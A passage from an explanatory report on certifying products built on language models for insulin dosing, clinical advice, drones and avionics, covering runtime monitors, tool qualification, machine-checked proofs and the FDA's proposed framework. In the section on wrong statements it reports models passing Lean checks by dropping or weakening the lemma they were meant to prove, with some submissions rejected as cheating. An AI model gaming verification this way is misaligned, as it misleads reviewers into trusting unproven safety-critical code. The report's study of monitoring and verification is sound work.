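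Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by a consultancy that takes devices through FDA review, leaves open whether the announcement refers to K253281 or to a newer clearance not yet in the public database. The law firm Steptoe thinks the announcement refers to the December clearance. Innolitics also notes press reports from 2024 that UpDoc used several language models, including GPT-4, but the FDA's record doesn't identify a model, a version or any settings.

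Official statements from 2026 seem to conflict with the company's. On 10 June, about two weeks before the announcement, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device enabled by generative AI. That could reflect only a lack of information in the public file. But after the FDA's discussion paper in August, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had still not authorised one.

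One possible explanation is that the FDA doesn't count a device as generative AI if the model only collects data and passes on instructions. Another is that the version it reviewed didn't contain a language model. The public documents don't show whether either is correct. Either way, the clearance is good evidence that the agency will accept a conversational front end on a conventional dose calculator, but very little evidence of its views on language models.

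### "This one's fifty-nine"

If a calculator computes the dose instead of the model, the model can't invent one, but it can still give the calculator the wrong number. Innolitics says the highest-risk question then becomes "Will the model extract and route the right facts?"

Suppose a patient takes 20 units of long-acting insulin a night. In this invented plan, the software adds 2 units if the average of the last three morning glucose readings is above 130 milligrams per decilitre. If any reading is below 70, it tells the patient to eat something sweet and cuts the dose by 4 units.

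The last two readings were 138 and 141. This morning the meter shows 59, which is dangerously low, and the patient says, "This one's fifty-nine." The model transcribes this as "one fifty-nine" and records 159. The average is now 146, so the software raises the insulin dose to 22 units. The algorithm has met all its requirements, but the software should have lowered the dose to 16 units and told the patient to eat.

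The table shows how some possible checks would deal with this. The FDA's documents describe all of them except the first and the fifth.

| Check | Does it catch the error? |
|---|---|
| Reject impossible readings | No. A reading of 159 is common in type 2 diabetes |
| Limit each dose change to 20% by default | No. The increase is only 10% |
| Wait 3 to 10 days between increases | No, though it slows the damage if errors continue |
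| Ask about symptoms, and change the dose or lock the app if there are any | Only if the patient feels unwell, mentions it, and the model records it correctly |
| Read the number back to the patient | Usually, if the patient is paying attention |
| Take the reading directly from a connected meter | Yes. The number never passes through the model |
| Let the clinician see a log of readings | Probably not, because 159 looks ordinary |

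The limits on dose changes reduce the harm from a single error more than they reduce the chance of it. They protect less against repeated errors. Four increases of 20% would take the dose from 20 units to about 41, and with three days between increases, the fourth could come as soon as nine days after the first. The only remaining limit would then be the maximum dose in the clinician's plan.

Ordinary code should produce the read-back by fetching the stored number from the database and putting it on the screen. If the model writes the question itself, it might write "You said 59, is that right?" when the database contains 159.

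The model could also introduce an error when it relays the dose to the patient. Patients can receive their instructions by voice or chat, so the calculator could produce 16 and the model could say 60. Limits on the calculation wouldn't prevent this, because the calculation was right. The safest design shows the dose in a fixed template that the model can't edit. The FDA's documents don't describe how UpDoc handles this, or what the agent does when a patient asks an open question, such as whether to skip tonight's injection after drinking.

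Containment does make the model easier to test, because testers can check whether it recorded the number the patient said. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 representative readings without a mistake would support an error rate below 1 in 1,000. If 10,000 patients each reported one reading a day, the model might still record up to ten of them wrongly, though most of the errors would be harmless. The public file gives no such rate. Testing also remains somewhat difficult because patients don't always recite just a number. One might say, "Fifty-nine, no, that was yesterday, today's was one forty."

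### When the text is the medical advice

In the European product Prof. Valmed, a doctor types a question, and a language model writes an answer about diagnosis or treatment, with references. The product has no separate calculator to work out the answer. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches a database of medical sources and gives the relevant passages to the model.

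Its maker obtained a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. According to VDE's *Medical co-pilot* (2025), a press release from an organisation that helped to develop the product, it was the first AI tool for clinical decision support that a notified body had certified in class IIb. Notified bodies are accredited assessors of higher-risk devices in Europe. Class IIb means medium to high risk (heise online, *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*).

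Prof. Valmed, a chatbot whose output is a language model's own text, has already passed a certification scheme. The methods and results of its certification tests aren't public. In *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*, Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026) ran their own test. They asked the chatbot 130 questions based on American neurology guidelines, four times each, and had two people rate the answers.

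| Rating | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 76.2% |
| Inaccurate | 14.6% |
| Wrong, which includes very incomplete or potentially dangerous answers | 6.9% |
| Refused | 2.3% |

The rating changed between repetitions for 17 of the questions. Prof. Valmed did significantly better than eight of the 16 other models or configurations that had been given the same test, and significantly worse than one. The questions were already public, so some of them may have been in the model's training data. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that the CE mark is evidence that a product meets the regulations and doesn't imply that it performs better. They add that certified products may fall behind, because a significant change to the model may need a new assessment.

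*Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) tested the three systems on 60 written cases, many involving rare diseases. Prof. Valmed put the correct diagnosis first in 23.3% of cases, compared with 26.7% for ChatGPT-5 Thinking and 35% for OpenEvidence, a free medical tool. The differences between individual systems weren't statistically significant. In a study by Inojosa, Ramezanzadeh and colleagues (2025) in *Education Research*, Prof. Valmed scored slightly higher on exam questions about multiple sclerosis than the models it was compared with, but again the difference wasn't significant.

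None of this would be acceptable for software that acted on its own answers. The product's safety case presumably relies on the person who reads them. *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark*, an article by its competitor iatroX, reports that the instructions for use restrict the product to people with medical training and warn against basing a decision on it alone. The doctor is therefore the monitor, and the fallback is whatever the doctor would have done without the tool.

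A doctor is a much more flexible monitor than a program, but not an independent one, because people tend to ask about things they don't know, which are also the things they are least able to check. References should help, but Kremer and colleagues found that Prof. Valmed often cited sources that appeared unrelated to the case. A doctor who has to look everything up again saves little time.

### Checking a drone's judgement

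A program can roughly judge some decisions that fall between a dose, which ordinary code can calculate, and a diagnosis, which only a doctor can check. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) studies one such decision in drones that search for missing people. A conventional safety envelope keeps a drone inside its permitted area and away from obstacles, but a drone can stay within those limits and still waste an hour searching the wrong side of a river. The paper's "cognition envelope" separately checks whether a decision makes sense given the evidence.

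When a drone photographs a possible clue, such as a mitten, a GPT-4 model describes it, judges whether it belongs to the missing person, proposes areas to search and decides whether to involve a human operator. A program called the envelope checks only the proposed areas, not the model's reasoning, against its own map of where the person might be. For each small square of ground, it multiplies two numbers, one for whether the person could have walked there in the time available and one for how strongly features like trails and shorelines attract lost people. A second, simpler program checks how much time and battery power the search would use.

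The envelope then compares each proposed area with the alternatives by its rank and by the ratio of its score to the best area's score. It approves an area that does well on both measures, refers it to an operator if it reaches a lower threshold on either one, and otherwise rejects it. For instance, the second-best of 100 areas would rank very well, but an operator would have to review it if its score were only a hundredth of the best area's. The thresholds loosen when the map is uncertain.

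The researchers wrote ten missions, half of them based on real searches, and varied the clues, conditions and elapsed time to make 350 tests. These were the envelope's decisions when it used its original map:

| Location of the clue | Approved | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the expected search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Far from where the person was last seen | 26% | 30% | 44% |

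The envelope clearly approved plans involving implausible places less often, but these figures don't measure how often its approvals were correct. The researchers describe the results as a proof of concept.

They also ran a version that updated the map after each clue, which made approvals more common everywhere. Updating makes sense because a child's mitten is good evidence that the child was nearby, but the map updates only if the language model has classified the clue as relevant. If the model wrongly attributes a stranger's glove to the child, the map shifts towards the glove and the envelope becomes more likely to approve a search there. As with the misheard glucose reading, the check works correctly but relies on information the model supplied. The model rejected all ten irrelevant clues in the tests, so the experiment didn't show what happens when it accepts one. Ten correct rejections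 are also compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

### What the bounds leave out, and what they cost

A monitor can only enforce a rule that someone has written. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of monitor for language models: the simplest looks for forbidden words or patterns, another enforces rules about the subject matter, and a third tries to predict violations before they happen. For an insulin app, a useful rule about the subject matter would be that any dose in the message must equal the calculator's dose. For Prof. Valmed, the rule would have to be that the diagnosis is correct, and a program that could check this would make the language model unnecessary.

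Ferrando suggests that regulators who can't verify a model's internals might require runtime monitors backed by statistical evidence instead, though certification schemes would first have to recognise evidence gathered during operation. He also proposes using language models to turn written requirements into monitors. Engineers would have to validate those monitors independently, or a monitor and the model it checks could reflect the same misunderstanding.

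The fallback has to be available whenever the monitor triggers it. This was easy for the search drones, which carry on with their current task while an operator decides what to do. It's harder for an airliner, which can't stop in mid-air, so its backup has to keep it flying and eventually land it. Even when stopping is possible, it isn't always safe, as in the French example of a train beside a fire. When UpDoc locks, it tells the patient to seek medical attention, which is a reasonable fallback if a clinician answers. Late at night, though, the patient may have to decide alone whether to take the usual dose.

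Tight bounds also remove much of the reason for using a general-purpose model. The older d-Nav calculator already adjusts insulin from numbers typed on a keypad, and a connected meter makes the typing unnecessary. The model adds conversation, which may matter a great deal to someone who struggles with apps, but there is little public evidence of how much. UpDoc's founders ran a randomised trial of a voice assistant for insulin at Stanford, but it ended in 2022, before the company's first public claims about language models.

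Looser bounds would let the model do more but would also create more work for whoever checks it. With the original map, the drone operators would have had to review 43% of the plans for clues in the expected area. Steptoe expects the companies that follow UpDoc to let the model make a little more of the decision with each new product. Each time, the manufacturer will need either a new rule for the monitor to enforce or a person with enough time and knowledge to check the model.

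## Can a general-purpose model write software that is then certified?

A line of Ada in the thrust reverser's software is the same whether a person or a language model wrote it. A manufacturer can therefore limit a general-purpose model to development and install ordinary bounded software on the aircraft. Because the model's weights are not installed, nobody has to trace them to requirements or test them for a billion hours. The main concern is how much the developers rely on the model's work without checking it.

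Having a model write only the code wouldn't save much work. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of one verification tool, certifying a complex level A system costs more than $25 million and typically takes five years or more. Developers produce 3 to 12 lines of code a day, at about $100 a line. If Rapita Systems is right that writing source code takes 5% or less of the effort, at least 95% of the work would remain even if a model wrote all the code. To save more, the model would also have to help with the requirements, tests and reviews, which are the evidence that the code is right.

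### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification is evidence that developers can trust a tool. According to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), they need it when they rely on the tool's output without fully verifying it. A development tool, such as a code generator, can put an error into the product, while a verification tool, such as a coverage analyser, can only fail to detect one.

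The companion document DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on the software's own level and on what the tool does:

| Software level | Tool could put an error into the software | Tool could miss an error, and its result also justifies skipping other work | Tool could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
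| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A language model would need TQL-1 qualification if it wrote level A code that nobody checked. The requirements for a TQL-1 tool are much like those for level A software, so the model would fail for the same reasons it cannot be certified to run on the aircraft. Under DO-330, as Zietsman describes it, a developer can reuse even a qualified tool without further work only if its version, operating environment and requirements all stay the same. A hosted model that its supplier replaces every few months would repeatedly fail to meet these conditions.

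Developers can avoid this by checking everything the model produces. In September 2026, EASA told a conference of aviation authorities that AI tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". An organisation that relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The principle is older than AI. Avionics developers don't usually qualify their compilers, because they test the compiled program anyway.

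Rail is moving the same way. The draft amendment would keep the "not recommended" grade from applying directly to support tools. According to the project description in *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), a page from the Estonian standards body EVS, the amendment is also meant to provide guidance so that people interpret the rules on AI in these tools consistently.

Engineers can use a model to propose work much more easily than to approve it. If the model drafts a test and an engineer compares the test with the requirement, the engineer's check counts as the evidence. If the model looks for extra bugs after people have finished their own review, their review still counts as the evidence. But if the model reviews the code instead of the engineers, they are relying on its verdict, and the model needs qualification. Even TQL-5 requires them to define what the tool must do and show that it does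 so, which is hard for an instruction like "find every mistake".

### Coding rules, requirements and safety arguments

Early results on model-written code were poor. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five chatbots for a short checksum program that fully complied with MISRA C++, a set of rules that ban risky constructs. The programs were 52 to 69 lines long and had 13 to 67 violations each. DeepSeek-V3's program had the fewest but didn't compile. The test covered only one program per chatbot, and 12 of the 18 violations in GPT-4o's program came from a single line of test data.

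*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample of 822 functions from production code at AUMOVIO, a car-parts supplier. Models wrote each function again from its requirements and documentation, and automatic checkers then counted violations of rules inspired by the industry's standards.

| Author | Coding violations per C function | Coding violations per C++ function |
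|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, given the rules in its prompt | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Qwen3-32B, also trained on a curated set of AUMOVIO's code | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.63 | 2.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 2.61 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 0.84 |

Zinovyeva and colleagues don't believe that the models write better C than the engineers, although the models score higher. The study's checkers look for patterns in the text of the code, such as a test that a memory address is valid before the program uses it. Engineers often leave this test out because another part of the program has already done it, but a checker that examines one function at a time counts the omission as a violation. The models include the test everywhere and score well. In an embedded system, the extra branches take up memory and make the timing harder to analyse. The researchers also didn't measure whether any of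 the generated functions compiled or met their requirements.

Another experiment did check behaviour, though on a very small scale. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) had language models write two automotive modules. For one of them, a verification tool could prove that the engineers' version behaved as specified, but could not prove this for the models' versions.

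Models can also help turn written requirements into formulas, which is necessary before anyone can prove anything about the code. Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2025), in *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models*, reviewed 35 papers and found that tools were more reliable with short statements about one point in a program than with complete specifications. An older language-processing tool correctly formalised 71% of 222 automotive requirements at Bosch. SpecGen, which uses a language model, produced specifications that a verifier could confirm for 279 of 384 programs. The SpecGen figure needs some caution because a specification derived from a program may just describe the program's bugs. DO-178C gives no credit for tests derived from the code for the same reason.

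In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. But the models sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to be useful, and the researchers concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. All four models are now well out of date, so newer ones may do better.

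### A small checker for an untrusted author

All these results leave somebody to read the model's work and judge it. A machine-checked proof removes much of that reading.

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs. A small program inside it, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This check is mechanical, even though finding the proof may take great ingenuity. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement it proves is true, no matter who or what wrote it.

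On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

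The same division of labour works for software. An engineer writes the statement to be proved, for example that Deploy equals A and (B or C) for every combination of inputs. An untrusted model supplies the code and a proof that the code satisfies the statement. The developer would rely on the kernel that checks the proof, not on the model, so the kernel is the tool that needs qualification. The kernel is bounded software with a definite specification, and because it can't put an error into the code, it would need only TQL-4 or TQL-5, even for level A software. DO-178C's formal methods supplement already lets proof replace some testing.

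The kernel can have bugs too. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are good at finding them, and Lean's developers published two reports on such flaws in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so developers can check one proof with all of them. Claude wrote one under close human supervision and proved that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming standard set theory is consistent. A second version of that kernel is written in another programming language, since the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

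### Proofs about software

Proofs about software used to take too much work for most projects. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives two well-known examples. CompCert, a verified C compiler, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines. The seL4 operating-system kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Models can now do much of this work. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a framework for proving things about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. An expert can spend days on one of its lemmas, the smaller results that make up a large proof. The researchers deleted the human proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's core and gave the model up to 30 retries on each. It proved every one, 79% on the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model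 time. It also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries. The model probably wasn't just recalling published proofs, because it also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean. But people had already designed the framework and stated every lemma.

Writing a whole program along with its proof is harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave models 43 software projects, with 2,705 specifications in total, and 90 minutes for each project. The models had to write the code and prove that it met every specification.

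| Model | Projects fully solved, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, medium setting | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the specifications at its highest setting but left 16 projects unfinished. The unproved 13% matters for certification because the code behind any unproved specification could contain a bug. The models tested were from mid-2026, and stronger ones have come out since. In a few cases, the models replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct but less efficient. That could be a problem in flight software, which has to finish each calculation on time.

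In the most impressive result so far, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of code from the encrypted messaging app Signal, as compiled for the processor. Avionics engineers would value a proof about the compiled program because it also covers any instructions the compiler added, which they have to examine at level A. However, the proof covered a test program for one-to-one messaging rather than Signal's whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

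The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People have to trust only about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 130 hours for the trusted part and about 16 working years for the whole proof.

Proved code has also stood up well to attack. In early 2026, a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the new version correct (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). In a later test described in *log who watches the watchers*, Claude attacked the new version overnight with about 106 million runs on malformed or random inputs. Bowne and Spindler (2026), in *Formally Verified Code*, report that the attack found two bugs, both outside the part the proof covered.

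None of these programs flies an aircraft or doses a drug, but the method is not specific to messaging or compression. The reverser's logic would be far easier to prove correct than any of these programs.

### A proof of the wrong statement

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that once proofs take little effort to produce, the remaining work is to define precisely what "correct" means. That definition is easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

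A true statement that is too weak is more dangerous than a false one, because its proof will succeed. For example, the system engineers' original sentence about the reverser limits when it may open but never requires it to open. A model could write `Deploy := False;`, which keeps the reverser closed, and prove in one step that the code complies.

A checked proof may also prove a different statement from the one people think it proves. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics results. Xena found that for around 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

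A model that is free to edit files can cause the same problem. Kan and colleagues note that it can pass the kernel's check by dropping or weakening the lemma it was supposed to prove, so their software also checks that the original statement is still there. Of the specifications GPT-5.5 left unfinished, Ye and colleagues' checks rejected 14% as attempts to cheat.

Models can help find bad specifications too. Ye and colleagues let them submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method doesn't catch the reverser that never opens, because its specification can be satisfied.

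### The same misunderstanding twice

Suppose the system engineers write that the reverser may open only when "the landing gear carries weight", and they mean both main legs. A model writes `A and (B or C)`, which requires weight on only one leg. It then writes tests 2, 3, 4 and 6, with expected results based on the same misreading. All four tests pass, and they achieve full MC/DC. If the model also translates the sentence into a formula with the same misreading, Lean will accept a proof that the code matches the formula. An engineer who understood the sentence would have expected the reverser to stay shut in tests 2 and 3, when only one leg carries weight, so both tests would have failed and exposed the mistake.

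DO-178C requires independent checking at the higher levels partly for this reason. Giving the tests to a second copy of the same model would at best satisfy the wording of that rule. Zinovyeva and colleagues list such shared blind spots among the main risks of their assistant, but didn't measure how common these are. A different model may help, but it could share the misreading, just as separately written programs can share failures. It seems safer for a person to settle the formal requirement and the expected test results before any model writes code.

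The reviewer may have too much to read. Yu and colleagues mention an air traffic control safety case of more than 500 pages that refers to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of such long cases may check the presentation more than the argument, and models can now produce such material much faster than anyone can study it. EASA also warns that people may trust an AI system's output too much or too little.

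The nine AUMOVIO developers who tried the coding assistant for two weeks didn't seem to trust it too much. Only one said that its code always followed the rules. They most often named the code-checking tool as the one they used most, and they also ran it on code they had written themselves. But they were volunteers trying something new, and a reviewer who has approved a thousand correct functions in a row may read the next one less carefully.

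## What would rules written for general-purpose models require?

Testing, containment and offline development all leave the existing standards in place. The remaining option is to write new rules. The most detailed outline so far is the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper from 18 August 2026. Generative AI models produce text, images or other content. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA thinks methods developed for bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not suit devices that use these models.

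The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes. It contains 26 questions, and the agency received more than 500 comments offering very mixed advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Formal guidance could be years away. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy case by case, and accepted its first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had authorised them.

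The FDA would examine the finished product, including its prompts, safeguards and any database it searches. A good result for the underlying model alone would not be enough. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the agency's position that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices." So even these rules would certify a product with a stated medical use that contains a general-purpose model, rather than the model itself.

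### How independent, and how bad if wrong

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid with two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. The least independent functions only give information, such as a score for a patient's risk of heart disease. The next level directs someone to act, for example by telling a patient to go to hospital. Above that are functions that take action themselves, under a clinician's supervision or, at the highest level, alone. The second axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

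Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low on the grid. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care or how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the device only gives advice. Among unsupervised actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because a mistake with the stroke treatment could quickly kill the patient.

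A manufacturer couldn't lower a function's risk level by adding "talk to your doctor" to its advice. The same output may also count as riskier if it goes to a patient, who is less able to check it than a doctor. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a conversation may start with general information and become more directive as it goes on. It also notes that a device that decides who needs urgent care can do harm by sending everyone to hospital, as well as by missing urgent cases.

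*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The grid uses a device's independence in place of probability, because the more a device does alone, the less chance anyone has to catch its mistakes. This is convenient when nobody knows the software's failure rate, but it ignores how often the device is wrong, so an excellent autonomous device and a poor one would fall in the same square.

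The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes of the FDA's grid but recommends that the FDA refine them. Covington adds that the FDA hasn't linked the grid to its existing device classes or explained how much evidence each region would require.

### Ten things to test

Suppose a company builds an adviser for adults with type 2 diabetes who take long-acting insulin every night. A language model recommends the dose, unlike in UpDoc, where ordinary code calculates it. The adviser never injects insulin itself, but it ranks high on the grid because patients usually follow its advice and an overdose can kill.

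The company would first put the whole product through benchmarks, which are reusable tests that don't involve patient care. The FDA lists ten elements, and the company would choose among them based on the device's use and risk. The table gives the FDA's names and codes as Innolitics reproduces them. The examples are invented.

| Element | A possible test of the insulin adviser |
|---|---|
| S.1 Safety-critical recognition and escalation | A patient asks about tonight's dose and mentions, four messages later, that she is sweating and shaking |
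| S.2 Scope maintenance and boundary adherence | A patient asks it to change his heart medicine too, and insists when it declines |
| S.3 Calibration, uncertainty, clinical deferral | A patient has just started steroids, which raise blood glucose, and the treatment plan doesn't mention them |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | A patient's kidneys are failing, so insulin stays in her body for longer |
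| E.2 Information gathering and analysis | Readings are high because the patient missed two injections, which the adviser learns only if it asks |
| E.3 Quantitative and measurement analysis | A meter uses different units, so 5.9 means about 106 milligrams per decilitre, not 59 |
| E.4 Communication and comprehension | A patient who reads poorly has to repeat the dose back correctly |
| R.1 Robustness, reliability, reproducibility | Testers ask the same question ten times, then reword it and change the order of the facts |
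| R.2 Subgroup performance | Speakers with different accents read out the same numbers |
| A.1 Agentic competencies | Only if the adviser can act, for instance by ordering insulin: it must stop for approval before placing an order |

Several of these tests check for problems that a single accuracy figure would hide. An adviser that refuses too many legitimate questions would fail S.2, so the company couldn't pass by making it refuse everything unusual. Under S.3, false confidence about disputed or outdated information would count as a safety failure. R.1 measures variation between runs instead of treating it as a reason to reject the device.

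### Where the pass mark comes from

The list specifies what the company should test but not how well the adviser must do. Lenz considers this the main omission. A manufacturer should derive its pass marks from design inputs, the written requirements for the device, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Lenz thinks that question should come before any discussion of risk or testing. She also observes that the FDA's new terms essentially describe verification and validation.

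Her objection matters because a test score can only be judged against a requirement. Suppose the adviser handles 97% of the test cases on low blood glucose correctly. If the requirement is "any reading below 70 must lead to advice to eat something sweet and not to increase the dose", the company would expect 100%. It can write that requirement, but it can't write one for every conversation about insulin. The company therefore still needs a specification for the behaviour it can describe, and can use competency tests to sample the rest.

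For the sampled part, the FDA suggests comparing the device with clinicians. The standard could be the consensus of a qualified panel or the performance of a median clinician in practice. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the FDA also asks whether to compare a device with what would happen without it. If patients currently wait six weeks for someone to review their dose, an adviser slightly worse than a specialist might still help them, so it could fail the comparison with the panel but easily pass the comparison with having no adviser.

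### From old records to a clinical trial

Benchmarks may miss problems that appear only with real patients in clinics, so the FDA would add a second stage, clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five forms of confirmation, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. A company wouldn't need all five, and not every device would need a trial.

| Form | How the insulin adviser might go through it | What it would leave open |
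|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | It recommends doses for 2,000 past patients | The records show what happened at the doctor's dose, not at the adviser's |
| Shadow deployment | It runs in a live clinic, but nobody treating the patient sees its advice | Whether patients would understand and follow the advice |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients, including one who plays down her symptoms | Whether real patients behave like the actors |
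| Clinician adjudication | Diabetes specialists judge its advice on real cases | Whether advice that specialists like leads to better blood glucose |
| Prospective study | Patients use it, and researchers follow their health | Harms too rare to appear in the study, and how the next version would do |

An adviser this high on the grid seems to need a prospective study, since only that kind of study shows what happens when patients take the doses it recommends. The FDA hasn't settled how large such studies should be or what they should measure. It also notes that some devices should be tested by evaluating the clinician and the AI together. That would suit Prof. Valmed better than the insulin adviser, which nobody supervises from night to night.

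### Launching with less evidence

The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after launch, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after every change to the model, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in performance.

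Innolitics has lobbied for this trade since 2024. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before anyone uses it, and may bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues after updates and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells help with FDA submissions, so it has an interest in making them cheaper, but it is right that a study before launch covers only one version of the model.

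The risk to patients in the meantime depends on how quickly monitoring finds a problem. Suppose 10,000 people each get one recommendation a day, and one recommendation in 10,000 is dangerous. Patients would then receive about 300,000 recommendations a month, 30 of them dangerous. If clinicians reviewed 500 recommendations a month at random, they would find a dangerous one about every 20 months, by which time patients would have received about 600. Reviewing every recommendation that was followed by a very low glucose reading would find them much faster. This is possible because insulin has a measurable effect within hours, whereas a device that gives advice about suspected cancer may have no such signal for years.

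Monitoring also needs people, and the trade magazine 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association, replying to an earlier FDA request, pointed to shortages of infrastructure and resources for checking AI devices in use. Lenz is sceptical because FDA guidance already lets the agency use data gathered after launch to settle some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. She adds that the FDA may need new legal powers to carry out its monitoring ideas, though its suggestions for review before launch seem to fit existing processes.

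### A confidential file on the model

The company behind the insulin adviser would probably rent its model from a large developer and know little about how it was trained. The FDA's proposed remedy is a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The developer would send the agency confidential information about the model. With the developer's permission, device companies could then refer to that information in their applications without seeing it. The file might cover the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, known failures in health care, results for different groups of patients, safeguards, and commitments to announce updates.

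The file would not count as approval of the model for any use. Each device company would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

This would help when a developer has information but won't give it to a small customer. Like a contract, though, it can't supply what the developer doesn't know. It may not supply much while it remains voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer whose health-care customers are a tiny part of its business might not bother. Innolitics thinks some developers would, to attract customers who want an easier review.

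The device company remains responsible for managing updates in any case. The FDA is considering responses to changes that range from a note in the company's own quality records to advance approval, with change control plans in between. The adviser's change control plan could require every new version of the model to pass the ten tests again before a patient uses it. But the company can enforce that only if its supplier gives notice of new versions and keeps the old one running during testing.

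### Can regulators license a model like a doctor?

The FDA calls this a competency-based approach and says it was inspired, at a high level, by how clinicians are evaluated and credentialed. The argument is that nobody could test an open-ended device on every case it might encounter, just as nobody tests doctors that way. Instead, doctors train, pass examinations, practise under supervision and are periodically re-evaluated. The benchmarks correspond to the examinations, and shadow deployment corresponds to a cautious kind of supervised practice.

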